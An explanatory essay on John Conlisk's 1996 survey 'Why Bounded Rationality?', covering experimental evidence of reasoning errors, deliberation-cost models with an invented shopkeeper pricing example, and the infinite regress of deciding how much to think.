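# Conlisk's "Why Bounded Rationality?" and the economics of deliberation costs

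## What did Conlisk argue in "Why Bounded Rationality?"

"Why Bounded Rationality?" is a survey article by John Conlisk, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, published in the Journal of Economic Literature in June 1996. Conlisk asks why economists should build limits on human reasoning into their models. Much of his answer is that thinking takes time and effort, which economists should count as costs.

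Conlisk was writing against the assumption of unbounded rationality, which holds that a decision maker always finds the best choice given the available information, as if thinking took no time or effort. Such a person may lack a great deal of information, such as next year's prices, but she immediately and correctly works out everything that follows from what she does know. Bounded rationality is decision making within the limits of a person's capacity to reason, remember and compute. Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. It was shorthand for his plan to replace "economic man" with agents whose information and computing power match those of real organisms. His best-known account of how such agents choose is satisficing, in which they look through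 the options and take the first satisfactory one, so they may well miss the best.

When "Why Bounded Rationality?" appeared in 1996, unbounded rationality had dominated economic modelling for decades. Gary Becker, a bold advocate of the assumption, had written in 1976 that all human behaviour could be viewed as maximizing utility from stable preferences. Conlisk had long worked on alternatives. In 1980 he compared the fitness of cheap imitation with that of costly optimization, and by 1988 he was modelling agents who choose how much costly thinking to do. His survey is therefore an argument for bounded rationality, though he also reports a good deal of evidence against it.

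### The four reasons

Conlisk sums up his case for bounded rationality as "evidence, success, methodology, and scarcity". The evidence comes from experiments and market data in which people fall short of the optimum. Success means that economists had used models of bounded rationality to explain behaviour that standard theory did not. Methodology refers to the traditional arguments for assuming unbounded rationality, which he thinks hold only under certain conditions. Scarcity is the claim that human cognition is a limited resource, so economists should account for its cost.

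Deliberation cost is the time, effort or other resources a person uses in working out what to do, as distinct from the cost of gathering information. For someone buying a used car, it includes the effort of working out what a mechanic's report implies about a fair price, but not the cost of getting the report. Deliberation cost explains why sensible people rely on rules of thumb, which psychologists call heuristics. These are simple decision rules that ignore part of the problem and can therefore err systematically. Someone who forecasts inflation by looking only at past inflation saves a lot of thought, but guesses too low for as long as inflation keeps rising. Conlisk himself notes that deliberation cost is awkward to put into a model, because deciding how much to think also takes thought.

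Conlisk writes that unbounded rationality "surely works well" in many contexts. He wants to know when and how often it fails.

### Evidence from experiments

Conlisk sorts the evidence into two kinds, though he admits that the line between them is vague. Direct evidence comes from giving individuals problems with objectively correct answers. In hundreds of such studies, mostly by psychologists, people saw patterns in random data, updated probabilities incorrectly, understated the significance of sample size and let sunk costs sway them. Conlisk stresses that these errors were systematic, because errors in a common direction will not cancel out across a large market as random ones might. Stronger incentives and more practice reduced the errors, though usually only in part. He also counts the exams that every economics professor gives as experiments, since professors still use "gallons of red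 ink" on the answers of students who have good reasons to get them right.

Confounded evidence comes from markets, games and other economic settings, where any test of rationality also tests other assumptions. If households don't smooth their spending over their lives as theory predicts, they may be reasoning badly, or the economist may have misdescribed what they want. Most of the striking anomalies in the survey are of this kind, including two worth tracing back to laboratory experiments.

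Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, gave 76 students at the University of Victoria a coffee mug, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered to swap the mug for a 400-gram Swiss chocolate bar. To trade, they only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. He gave 87 students in a second class the chocolate and offered them the mug, and let another 55 students choose between the two. Of the students who chose freely, 56 percent took the mug, but 89 percent of those given the mug kept it, and 90 percent of those given the chocolate kept the chocolate. Standard theory predicts that about the same share of students would prefer the mug in all three groups.

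He then checked the result with money. Students who started with chocolate bars valued them at about $1.83 each on average, against $0.90 among students who started with dollar bills. He had screened the classes for understanding of the bidding procedure, so confusion about the rules is an unlikely explanation. Whether the result shows bounded rationality is less clear. The mug experiment had no wrong answers, and a student who grows fond of a mug in ten minutes has made no logical error. The experiment is strong evidence against preferences that are independent of ownership, but much weaker evidence that the students would have traded if they had thought harder.

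The second anomaly, the winner's curse, arises in a problem that has a right answer, or nearly. When several bidders compete for something worth the same to all of them, such as an oil lease, each has to estimate its value, and the one who overestimates most tends to win. A careful bidder allows for this by bidding low, but one who doesn't will win and lose money. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) had 419 MBA students at Boston University, in groups of 4 to 26, bid for collections of coins and paper clips worth $8 each. The students' average estimate was too low, at $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. In 22 of the 48 auctions, however, the average winning bid was below $8. The students did not bid lower when they faced more rivals, though more rivals make it more likely that the winner has overestimated. They had overlooked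 an inference, which is the sort of failure Conlisk has in mind, although some of them may also have enjoyed winning.

Endowment effects still appear when instructors repeat mug experiments in class, at about 0.6 of a standard deviation across five small recent runs. Economists had noticed that experienced traders show a smaller gap between what they would pay for a good and what they would accept to part with it, but this could have been because people without the gap were the ones who became traders. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, induced trading experience in a field experiment and found that experience alone can remove the gap. Other errors are more persistent. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that arbitrary numbers kept influencing people's valuations in repeated markets.

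Experience also reduces the winner's curse, within limits. EconPort, an online library of experimental economics, reports that when Kagel and Levin (1986) brought back bidders with some experience, the curse disappeared in groups of three or four but persisted in larger groups, where bidders must make a bigger correction. Experience outside the laboratory was not enough by itself, since Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) found the curse among construction executives, who bid for contracts as part of their work.

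### Do individual errors matter in markets?

Even if people reason badly, markets, which economists mostly study, might still work well. Conlisk considers this possibility under his second reason, the success of models that include bounded rationality. The models give conflicting results.

Gode and Sunder (1993) ran a double auction, in which buyers and sellers all call out prices, and replaced the human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs that submitted random bids and offers but could not sell below their cost or buy above their value. Allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that traders realize, was close to 100 percent, even though the programs neither learned nor tried to make a profit. The high efficiency came almost entirely from the auction's rules. It depends on the rule that every transaction cancels all outstanding bids and offers, which forced the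 programs to keep drawing new ones. Sunder's *Importance of Being Intelligent* (2022) concludes that only some market outcomes are sensitive to traders' intelligence.

Akerlof and Yellen had argued in 1985 that small errors can have large effects. Payoffs usually change little near the optimum, so a small error does a firm little harm. Suppose, for example, that a firm loses a share of its profit equal to the square of its proportional pricing error. A price 10 percent off then costs the firm 1 percent of its profit, and a price 1 percent off costs it 0.01 percent, so it has little reason to think harder. But if many firms err in the same direction because they are all responding sluggishly to the same change in the economy, total output or the price level moves roughly in proportion to the error, not its square.

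Both results can be true because they concern different things. Gode and Sunder measured whether goods reach the people who value them most under one set of trading rules, whereas Akerlof and Yellen asked how far an equilibrium moves when mistakes are correlated. Conlisk reads the whole literature this way and concludes that bounded rationality matters in markets, "but not in a simple way".

### The case for unbounded rationality

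Most economists in 1996 knew that people make mistakes but still assumed unbounded rationality, and Conlisk lists eight arguments for doing so. The most influential is Milton Friedman's, from 1953, that people need not be unboundedly rational so long as they act approximately *as if* they were. For example, an expert billiards player knows no mechanics but still plays shots that a physicist would have to calculate. Conlisk replies that this argument is conditional. People sometimes act as if they had optimized and sometimes do not, and when they do not, by Friedman's own reasoning, economists should study bounded rationality.

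That is logically right, but a defender can argue that the condition often holds. Smith (1991), in *Rational Choice*, judged that most standard theory gives a correct first approximation to motivated behaviour in experimental markets, though he granted that it ignores the cost of decisions. Gode and Sunder's programs also partly support Friedman, since their markets reached the efficient outcome even though none of the programs optimized. This result supports the theory's prediction without showing that traders are rational.

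One explanation for why people would act as if they had optimized is that they learn to. Conlisk agrees that they do when they get plenty of practice and clear feedback on a simple, stable problem. Without those conditions, by the same reasoning, their errors should persist. A young person planning a career and a pension gets one attempt, and by the time feedback arrives, the world has changed. Conlisk compares her to a beginner at billiards, playing a first shot in bad light on a warped and moving table while friends and relatives guide the cue.

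Another answer is that those who fail to optimize do not survive. An experiment by Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006), in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, shows how hard it is to tell survival from learning. Six bidders competed for an item worth the same to all of them, and each saw a private signal within $15 of its true value. The highest of six such signals exceeds the value by $10.71 on average, so bidders who don't bid at least that far below their signal can expect to lose money if they win. Bidders who ran out of cash had to stop. Casari and colleagues varied the starting cash and the payment for returning a week later, which let them separate the effect of bidders improving from the effect of bidders leaving. Within the first session, even the worst bidders learned a lot, more than earlier studies had suggested. Between the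 sessions, most of the apparent learning came from abler bidders being more likely to return. Bidders with below-median college admission scores still suffered from the winner's curse in the second week.

This evidence partly supports both arguments, since bidders did learn and losses did drive people out. But the bankrupt bidders only left an experiment. Conlisk allows that the survival argument has some force for firms, but it has much less for individuals, because a consumer who shops wastefully lives on less and stays in the market. Some theorists reply that swindlers could take all such a person's money by selling her a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave her poorer. Conlisk answers that people can refuse such offers, for instance by hanging up the phone. Selection may even favor less rational investors, since De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 how traders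 who take on too much risk can earn higher returns than unboundedly rational ones and come to dominate a market.

Conlisk also addresses the argument that people do not leave $20 bills lying on the sidewalk, so an economist who has found someone's best opportunity has also found what they will do. He supposes instead that the bill is in one of several hundred cracks in the pavement, and that only a long chain of clues reveals which one. Many people would then reasonably walk past. A likely real example in his survey is that buyers of large appliances tend to choose models that are cheap to buy but expensive to run, even though at plausible discount rates the later energy bills outweigh the saving. People rarely buy such appliances, so becoming an expert may not be worth the effort. The $20 bill argument is strongest where people look for such opportunities for a living. Conlisk has little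 doubt that competition removes much of the predictability from share prices, though he also lists the patterns that remain.

Three of the eight arguments need less attention. One is that economists should not quarrel with the success of optimizing models. Conlisk answers that they often find the pattern in the data first and then choose a utility function to fit it. Another is that such models are easier to work with. He answers that macroeconomists had to reduce the whole economy to a single representative person to keep theirs manageable. The third is that economics is by definition the study of optimization. Conlisk prefers the more usual definition, the study of scarcity, which also covers scarce reasoning. Becker had by then softened somewhat, remarking in his Nobel lecture, "My work may have sometimes assumed too much rationality".

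The strongest remaining objection is that bounded rationality lacks discipline. People can be wrong in countless ways, so economists who give up optimization may end up with a separate story for every fact. Conlisk replies that economists can be just as undisciplined with utility functions, and that deliberation cost imposes its own discipline because departures from the optimum should vary systematically with the cost of thinking. This is a good reply, but that discipline is still only a promise. His sample of models spreads "in all directions", by his own account, and very few of them include an explicit deliberation cost. Until someone measures that cost independently, economists can use it to explain any mistake after the fact, as easily as they can use a well-chosen utility function. To provide the discipline Conlisk describes, they have to specify in advance what thinking costs and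 how much it improves decisions, then check whether people's errors fit the prediction.

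## How can the cost of thinking be put into an economic model?

Conlisk specifies how much a decision improves with thought by using a deliberation technology, a function that maps an amount of costly thought to the resulting decision. The idea comes from production theory, in which a factory turns labour and machinery into goods. A decision maker similarly turns time and effort into better decisions.

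### The deliberation technology

Suppose a shopkeeper has to choose a price, X. Her payoff is Π(X), and a single price, X*, makes it as large as possible. She has all the information she needs to find X*, but the calculation is long. She also has a rule of thumb, X0, such as charging last year's price, which takes no thought at all. Let T be the effort she puts into thinking and C the cost of each unit of effort. Conlisk writes the decision she reaches as

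X(T) = G(T, X*, X0, u)

where u is a random disturbance. He includes it because thinking is unpredictable. If she knew exactly where her reasoning would lead, she would already have the answer.

Conlisk puts three conditions on G. With no thinking (T = 0), the decision maker follows her rule of thumb, X0. As T grows, the expected squared distance between her decision and X* falls. As T goes to infinity, her decision converges to X*. When T is positive but finite, her decision is a mixture of habit, reasoning and luck, and how rational she looks depends on how costly thinking is.

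The shopkeeper now faces two problems, for which Conlisk has a compact notation:

- P is the original problem: choose X to make Π(X) large.
- F(P) is the problem of how hard to work on P: choose T to make E{Π[X(T)]} − CT large.

E stands for the expected value, so F(P) asks for the best average payoff after subtracting the cost of thinking. (Conlisk assumes here that she is neutral towards risk.)

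A psychologist might object that G looks nothing like human thought. Conlisk replies that production functions don't look much like factories either, and that both exist to represent trade-offs simply. That is fair, but economists can estimate a production function from records of hours worked and goods shipped. There are no such records for units of thought, so experimenters usually have to rely on response times.

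### A worked example

Conlisk gives no numbers, so the following case is invented for illustration. Let the payoff be Π = 100 − (X − X*)², the best price 50 and the rule of thumb 40. The rule misses by D = 10, so a shopkeeper who follows it earns 100 − 10² = 0. Suppose that thinking works like this:

X(T) = X0/(1+T) + X*·T/(1+T) + noise

The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of D√T/(1+T). Her expected squared error is the sum of D²/(1+T)², from the remaining bias toward the rule of thumb, and D²T/(1+T)², from the noise. This sum equals D²/(1+T), which falls as she thinks more, and all three of Conlisk's conditions hold.

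Her expected net payoff is 100 − D²/(1+T) − CT. A little more thought gains her D²/(1+T)² per unit and costs her C per unit, so she should stop when the two are equal. The optimal amount of thought is therefore T* = D/√C − 1 when this is positive, and T* = 0 otherwise.

| Cost per unit, C | Best effort, T* | Expected loss from error | Total cost of thinking | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 81 |
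| 4 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 64 |
| 25 | 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

When C = 4, her price averages 48, with a standard deviation of 4. On average she still errs towards last year's price, but the gain from correcting this would not cover the cost of the extra thinking. An observer who ignored that cost would call the error a bias.

Total spending on thinking rises and then falls as each unit gets more expensive. So an economist can't tell from low spending alone whether someone finds thinking very cheap or very expensive. The person in the example thinks only if D² is greater than C, which means her rule of thumb has to be bad enough to be worth questioning.

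### Four kinds of model

After writing down P or F(P), an economist must still specify how the agent deals with it. Under optimal closure, the agent solves the problem exactly, while under adaptive closure, the agent follows some other rule, such as learning or imitation. Conlisk pairs each problem with each closure to get four categories of model. The shopkeeper example with C = 4 can illustrate them.

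| | Optimal closure | Adaptive closure |
|---|---|---|
| Problem P | She charges exactly 50. | She charges last year's 40, or copies a rival. |
| Problem F(P) | She thinks for exactly 4 units. | She adjusts her effort by trial and error, perhaps thinking longer after a bad year. |

In 1996, the vast majority of economic models assumed unbounded rationality, treating P with optimal closure. Most models of bounded rationality treated P with adaptive closure, and only the few that included an explicit deliberation cost treated F(P).

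In 1964, William Baumol and Richard Quandt named the optimal version of F(P) "optimal imperfection," in which a person refines a calculation until the marginal cost of doing so equals the marginal expected gain. In the example, this happens when 100/(1+T)² equals 4. Baumol and Quandt thought the condition was easy to formulate, but Conlisk remarks that they did not present such a model and that few economists had done so since.

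Optimal imperfection differs from unbounded rationality because the agent gets only T right, though she is still optimizing something. Her price remains a blend of habit, thought and noise, and an economist who watched her prices would see errors that vary with C. A more serious worry is that finding T* also takes thought, and may be harder than the original problem. Conlisk accepts this, and defends optimal imperfection as a possible "compromise of expedience" that at least counts the cost of thinking once.

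### Thinking costs and information costs

Economists were already used to treating information as costly. Conlisk points out that gathering information and thinking about it are both inputs to a decision, and that T in his model behaves much like a sample size. He finds it curious that economists embraced the cost of information but avoided the cost of thinking, so that theorists had to pass off imperfect thinking as imperfect information.

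His example is 1982 work by David Kreps and colleagues on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. If the players know which round is the last, standard theory predicts that they will defect in that round, therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the first. Real players often cooperate. Kreps and colleagues assumed that both players are unboundedly rational but that one suspects the other might not be, which is enough to produce cooperation. Conlisk calls the device clever but wonders whether it is strained.

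The two costs still differ. A buyer's mistake comes from a lack of information if learning a new fact corrects it, and from a lack of deliberation if she only needs to be shown what follows from facts she already had. Liu (2026) models the second case mathematically in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. The decision maker has received a signal, such as a company's financial disclosure, and knows exactly what process generates such signals, but she still has to work out how likely each possible state of the world was to produce this one. Liu proves that unless one action is best in every state, no efficient method finds the best action for every such process, given a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

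The result holds even when only two signals are possible, so it does not depend on having a large amount of data. It concerns worst cases and does not show that everyday decisions are this hard, but it does show that deliberation can take a lot of computation even when information is free. Liu also finds that in the hard cases no efficient deterministic method can guarantee, for every signal, even slightly more than a person could guarantee by ignoring the signal. In the shopkeeper's case, thinking a bit more makes the decision a bit better, but that need not be true in these hard cases.

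### Models with costly thinking

Conlisk's first model, in *Costly Optimizers versus Cheap Imitators* (1980), gives people just two ways to behave instead of using the smooth function G. Chaves (2015) describes the model in *Essays on Bounded Rationality*. The best choice shifts at random from one period to the next. Optimizers find it and pay a fixed cost. Imitators pay nothing and act on an impression based on the population's past choices, so they are always somewhat behind. Each child takes up one role for life, and is more likely to become an optimizer if optimizers have been common and successful.

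If optimizing is cheap enough, everyone ends up doing it. If it is expensive enough, the population settles at a mixture of optimizers and imitators. Imitators do better when there are more optimizers to copy, because the average choice is then closer to the best one. The mixed population is a counterexample to the claim that people who fail to optimize do not survive, though Chaves notes that Conlisk assumes how individuals behave and does not derive it. Sethi and Franke (1995) found a similar result in a model of producers who either follow a free forecasting rule or pay to forecast correctly. Cheap optimization and a volatile environment favoured the producers who paid, but those using the free rule generally persisted.

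In a second 1996 paper, Conlisk added a full deliberation technology to a market model. Each firm has a default quantity and can pay for a noisy estimate of its best output, and it produces a weighted average of the two. A higher cost of thinking raises the expected price and leaves fewer firms in the market, but it can either increase or reduce market fluctuations.

More recently, Ilut and Valchev's *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers* (2023) applied costly thinking to household saving. In their model, a household knows exactly how much money it has but not how much of it to spend, whereas in most models of limited attention, people see their circumstances imperfectly but know the best response to whatever they believe. The household begins each period with an estimate drawn from past deliberations, giving more weight to those it made at similar levels of wealth. It can then think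 further to get a new, noisy insight into the right level of spending, and a more precise insight costs more. As with the shopkeeper, there is a threshold, and the household thinks only when it is uncertain enough about its first estimate.

Households therefore reason less in familiar situations, and some fall into what Ilut and Valchev call learning traps. For example, a household that overestimates how much it should spend runs down its savings until it reaches its borrowing limit. It stays near that limit because it spends any extra income in its usual way. As having little money becomes familiar, the household grows confident in its spending decisions and stops reconsidering them. No household in the model starts out with a bias, but errors like this last because they keep households in situations where they see no reason to think again.

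In the working-paper version of Ilut and Valchev (2020), households in the model spend an average of 29 cents of an extra dollar, compared with 5 cents in the same model when thinking is free. Credible estimates from real data range from about 20 to 60 cents. Wealth inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, is 50 percent higher than when thinking is free. When Ilut and Valchev replaced costly reasoning with random errors, the errors tended to cancel out and the model behaved much like the standard one.

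They chose the cost of reasoning so that the poorest fifth of households would have roughly no wealth, as in the United States, so matching that fact is not evidence for the model. The spending figure is a better test because they did not fit the model to it. This goes some way towards the discipline that Conlisk promised, since one cost, fitted to one fact, helps to account for others. But they still inferred the cost from behaviour, and nobody measured it separately. The households also learn only by reasoning. Ilut and Valchev (2024), in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, have since added learning from the results of past choices.

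Rebelo, Santana and Teles (2025), in *Behavioral Sticky Prices*, build on the 2023 model and ask what firms would do if their customers thought this way. A household reconsiders how much of a product to buy only when its uncertainty about the right amount exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher when thinking is more costly and when other products are closer substitutes. Some firms benefit from customers who mistakenly buy too much, and these firms keep their prices unchanged so that customers don't reconsider. If firms' costs rise substantially, all firms raise their prices to avoid losses, but if costs fall, the firms whose customers buy too much leave their prices unchanged. Prices then rise quickly and fall slowly, a pattern economists have documented in real markets and call "rockets and feathers".

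Rebelo and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which kept its standard plan at $7.99 from November 2010 to May 2014, then raised the price for new subscribers but let existing ones keep the old price for two more years. This fits the model, but a firm might do the same to avoid angering customers, an older explanation of sticky prices.

### Do higher stakes produce more thought and better decisions?

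If people weigh the cost of thinking against its benefits, they should think more when more money is at stake. In the shopkeeper's case, multiplying her payoff by S changes the best effort to T* = D√(S/C) − 1. With C = 4, raising the stakes 100-fold increases her effort from 4 units to 49 and cuts her expected squared error from 20 to 2. The exact numbers depend on the invented G. But whenever G meets Conlisk's conditions and losses grow with the square of the error, higher stakes should never reduce effort, and any extra effort should reduce errors.

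Early experiments suggested that the cost of deciding matters. Conlisk cites experiments that Mark Pingle reported in 1992 and others that Vernon Smith and James Walker described in 1993. Smith and Walker argued that people balance the benefit of a better decision against the effort of reaching it. They also stressed that repeated trading for significant stakes can bring behaviour closer to the optimum, but only gradually.

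Some evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that stakes matter. In *Bidding Behavior and Decision Costs in Field Experiments*, List and Reiley (2002) sold nearly $10,000 worth of sports cards in sealed-bid auctions. Bidders showed more of the strategic bidding that theory predicts for cards worth about $70 than for cards worth about $3.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, ran a much harder test. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems with correct answers, chosen because people usually get them wrong. One asked for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. It is tempting to say 10, but the answer is 5. Others tested whether people ignore base rates, let an arbitrary number influence their answers or check the right cards to see whether a rule holds. Each student first answered two questions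 without a bonus. Then, on a different type of problem, 636 students could earn 130 shillings for a correct answer, about $1.30, and 600 could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income.

The students with more at stake thought longer, and perhaps harder. Their response times were 39 percent higher on average than with the standard bonus, with increases of 24 to 52 percent depending on the task. But their answers hardly improved. On questions like the bat and ball, the share of correct answers rose from 38 to about 48 percent. In the other five tasks, Enke and colleagues could not distinguish any change from chance, and the samples were large enough to rule out big improvements in most of those tasks. They had also surveyed 68 economists and students of experimental economics, who predicted on average that the larger bonus would improve performance by about 25 percent.

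The model's prediction about effort holds, but its prediction about errors mostly fails. The model could still fit these results if G is nearly flat for these problems. Across the tasks, an extra minute was associated with a rise of only about one percentage point in the chance of a correct answer. Enke and colleagues suggest that many students lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which more effort does not easily supply. In that case Conlisk's third condition does not hold for everyone, because some people would not reach X* however long they thought.

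A flat G does not explain everything, though. The experimenters paid for one of the two bonus questions, picked at random, so if the extra minute caused the improvement, it was worth about 65 shillings on average to a student with the large bonus. That is 3,900 shillings an hour, nearly a third of the median monthly income. Yet none of the students used all of their 100 minutes. Either they found thinking extremely unpleasant or they did not expect it to help.

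The students' confidence supports the second explanation. On questions like the bat and ball, they rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 on average, though most of their answers were wrong, and higher stakes barely changed how sure they felt. In the model, T* depends on D, the distance by which the rule of thumb misses, but a real person has to guess D. If the shopkeeper believed her price was off by 1 when it was off by 10, at C = 4 she would not think at all, and she would lose 100. The cost of thinking can explain such an error only together with a mistaken belief about how much there is to gain, much like the belief that keeps Ilut and Valchev's households in their traps.

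## Does counting the cost of thinking lead to an infinite regress?

The shopkeeper in the example knew how far off last year's price was, so she could calculate how much thought to give it. A real shopkeeper would first have to work out how far off the price was, and the example leaves out that effort. An economist can add this effort to the model, but doing so creates a new problem that also takes effort to solve, and so on without end.

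### How the regress arises

In Conlisk's notation, the operation F adds to a problem the cost of solving it. F(P) therefore includes the cost of solving P but not the cost of solving F(P). F²(P) includes that cost but not the cost of solving F²(P). Every further problem in the series also omits the cost of solving it, so an economist who wants to explain all behaviour as optimization never seems to reach a complete model.

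The regress matters because each problem is often harder than the one before. The best amount of effort for the shopkeeper depends on D, the distance between last year's price of 40 and the best price. If she knew that D was 10, she would know that the best price was either 30 or 50, and would have nearly solved P. F(P) is also broader than P, since it concerns every amount of time she might spend and everything she might conclude. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) rejects reasoning about reasoning as a basis for bounded rationality because it leads to a regress and because the higher problem is typically harder than the lower one.

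Others had noticed the regress before Conlisk. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as a choice would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". In 1975 Sidney Winter saw a possible problem of self-reference in any optimization that accounts for its own costs. Leif Johansen concluded in 1977 that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds". But most economists never mentioned the regress, and by 1996 Conlisk had found only three papers that discussed it in any detail.

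### Stopping at F(P)

Conlisk advises economists to stop at F(P), at least to begin with. He considers P and F(P) sensible questions about behaviour, but he finds F²(P), the question of how much to think about how much to think, too convoluted. He does not calculate what a modeller loses by stopping at F(P), but the shopkeeper example gives some idea.

If she chooses her effort well, her expected loss from errors and thinking together is 2√(D²C) − C, which is 36 when D² is 100 and C is 4. Now suppose that D², the average squared miss, is 100 in a calm year and 400 in a turbulent one, and that the two kinds of year are equally likely. She has the facts to tell which kind of year this is, but has not yet thought them through. The table compares this case with one in which D² differs much more between the two kinds of year.

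| Average loss when C = 4 | D² is 100 or 400 | D² is 4 or 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps the rule of thumb | 250 | 20,002 |
| She chooses T knowing only the odds | 59.25 | about 562 |
| She learns D² first, at no cost | 56 | 400 |
| Most that learning D² can save | 3.25 | about 162 |

In the first case, choosing T sensibly saves her about 191, and learning D² first saves at most another 3.25, which is less than the cost of one unit of thought. Solving F³(P) and all the later problems can only help her capture part of the same 3.25, so a modeller who ignores them loses very little.

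In the second case, she would think for about 70 units if she knew only the odds. When D² is 4, she spends about 279 on thought to correct an error that would have cost her only 4. When D² is 40,000, she should have thought for 99 units. Learning D² first would be worthwhile even if it took 40 units of thought.

The cases differ so much because a moderate mistake about effort adds little to her loss, while a large one adds a lot. When D² is 100, the best value of 1 + T is 5, and choosing half or double that raises her loss only from 36 to 46. The best values differ by a factor of 2 in the first case and by a factor of 100 in the second. Stopping at F(P) is therefore reasonable for someone who knows roughly how much a decision matters, but riskier for someone facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a first pension.

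These sums support Conlisk's advice to modellers, but they don't explain how the shopkeeper knows when to stop. She would have to do the same sums to learn that they weren't worth doing, unless someone else had already done them for her, as a designer can for a machine.

Conlisk also responds that the decision maker may not need to calculate at all. She might adjust her effort by trial and error until she settles on the best amount. Optimal imperfection would then describe the end point of her learning. For this to work, he says, similar problems must keep recurring and stay hard enough to need thought, the best amount of effort must be the same each time, and she must actually converge on it.

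He calls these conditions "delicate", and the first two conflict. If the problem hardly changes, she can reuse her old answer without thinking, but if it changes enough to need fresh thought, the best amount of effort will probably change too. Convergence may also be very slow. When D² is 100, thinking for 6 units instead of 4 lowers her payoff by only about 2.3 a year on average, while luck can easily move it by 20 or more. She would need hundreds of years of results to notice the difference, though she loses little by never noticing it. A shop that sets thousands of similar prices could learn much faster.

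### Following the regress to its end

Conlisk doubts that the series usually converges, or that its limit would describe a problem anyone faces. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, had shown that a related series does end. He asked whether economists contradict themselves when they assume that someone cannot find the best action but can find the best way of deciding.

Lipman's example is a choice between $100 for certain and a payment that depends on a particular 500-digit number. The payment is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person choosing can see the number, so she has all the information she needs, but she doesn't know whether it is prime. He therefore treats her as uncertain about the payment, even though one of the two possibilities she considers is logically impossible.

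Because she is uncertain, she has the new option of testing the number before choosing. Suppose, with invented figures, that she thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not, so that either payment is worth $100 to her on average. If she tests first, she can take the larger payment, for an average of $150 before the cost of the test. But she may not know that cost. If she thinks $10 and $90 are equally likely, testing is worth $100 on average, no better than choosing straight away. If she could find out the cost first, she would test only when it was $10, and her average would rise to $120. Asking a mathematician about the cost is therefore another option, worth up to $20, but she may be uncertain about the mathematician too.

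Lipman looks for a fixed point, meaning a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the decision maker's uncertainty about those options. He starts with her basic actions and works out what she is uncertain about. He then adds every procedure that could reduce that uncertainty, works out what she is uncertain about with the larger set, and repeats the process.

The set of procedures is still incomplete after steps 1, 2, 3 and so on through all the finite numbers. Each step adds only procedures that deal with uncertainty from earlier steps, so no finite step contains a procedure that investigates the uncertainty from every finite step in turn. She could follow such a procedure once all the finite steps are in place.

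Lipman therefore continues the series with transfinite ordinals, which number the steps that come after all the finite ones. The series eventually stops growing because each procedure can branch in only so many ways, and each computation can draw on only so many parts of her uncertainty. If the series is long enough, everything a procedure draws on appears before some earlier step, so the set already contains that procedure. The finite steps are enough under stronger assumptions, for example that computations have finitely many possible results, draw on finitely many parts of her uncertainty, and stop within a fixed number of steps. These assumptions seem reasonable for people, though Lipman points out that there is usually time for one more computation.

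The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, objects that decision problems this elaborate have little to do with the ones that limited people face. Lipman has a good answer for modelling purposes, which is that the economist goes through the series, while the person just takes the option that looks best to her. We can say without contradiction that she optimizes, because her limits lie in how she sees her options.

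She may misjudge them. Someone who thinks the number is 60 percent likely to be prime, and sees no worthwhile way to check, will take the $100. Yet only about one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime, so if someone picked the number at random, she has turned down an almost certain $200.

The more serious objection is that Lipman takes these perceptions as given. His proof shows that a fixed point exists but not how to find it for a particular person, and an economist can explain almost any choice by supposing that it looked best at the time. Lipman acknowledges that a complete theory would have to derive people's perceptions from the problem they face, and that even the problem's layout could matter. A player will probably notice if the second of 45,000 strategies is always better than the first, but she may well miss the better strategy if it is 20,000th on the list.

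Lipman therefore answers a question about how to model limited reasoners, but he does not predict what they will do. His result justifies assuming that the shopkeeper thinks for as long as seems best to her, but not that she thinks for exactly 4 units. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) comes closer to a prediction about games. It treats each further level of reasoning as extra information processing, so a player's reasoning stops when her resources run out. To predict where it stops, an economist would still need to measure those resources.

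### Harmful and harmless regresses

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that intelligent action cannot always depend on prior intelligent planning, because that planning would itself need planning. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress does not by itself refute a theory. For example, game theorists often assume that all players know the rules, know that the others know them, and so on forever, but they can also define this common knowledge without mentioning infinity.

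Mongin calls a regress of decisions harmless if it reaches a level after which the recommended decision stays the same, and "vicious" if it does not. The shopkeeper's regress is harmless when D² is either 100 or 400 and finding out which value it has takes at least one unit of thought, because at every level beyond F(P) her best choice is still to set T from the odds alone.

Mongin's example of a harmful regress, adapted from his 1988 work with Bernard Walliser, is a firm that chooses its output according to the wage. Suppose it should make 500 units when the wage is low and 300 when it is high. The firm pays programmers to work out its rule, and a rule with more distinct outputs costs more. When the wage is low, "always make 500" gives the same output as the full rule and costs less, so a firm that counts programming costs should prefer it. When the wage is high, it should prefer "always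 make 300". But choosing between these two rules according to the wage is itself a rule with two outcomes, so the firm can save money by simplifying that rule too, and so on at every level. Mongin shows that under this assumption about costs, the regress converges only if the best output is the same at every wage.

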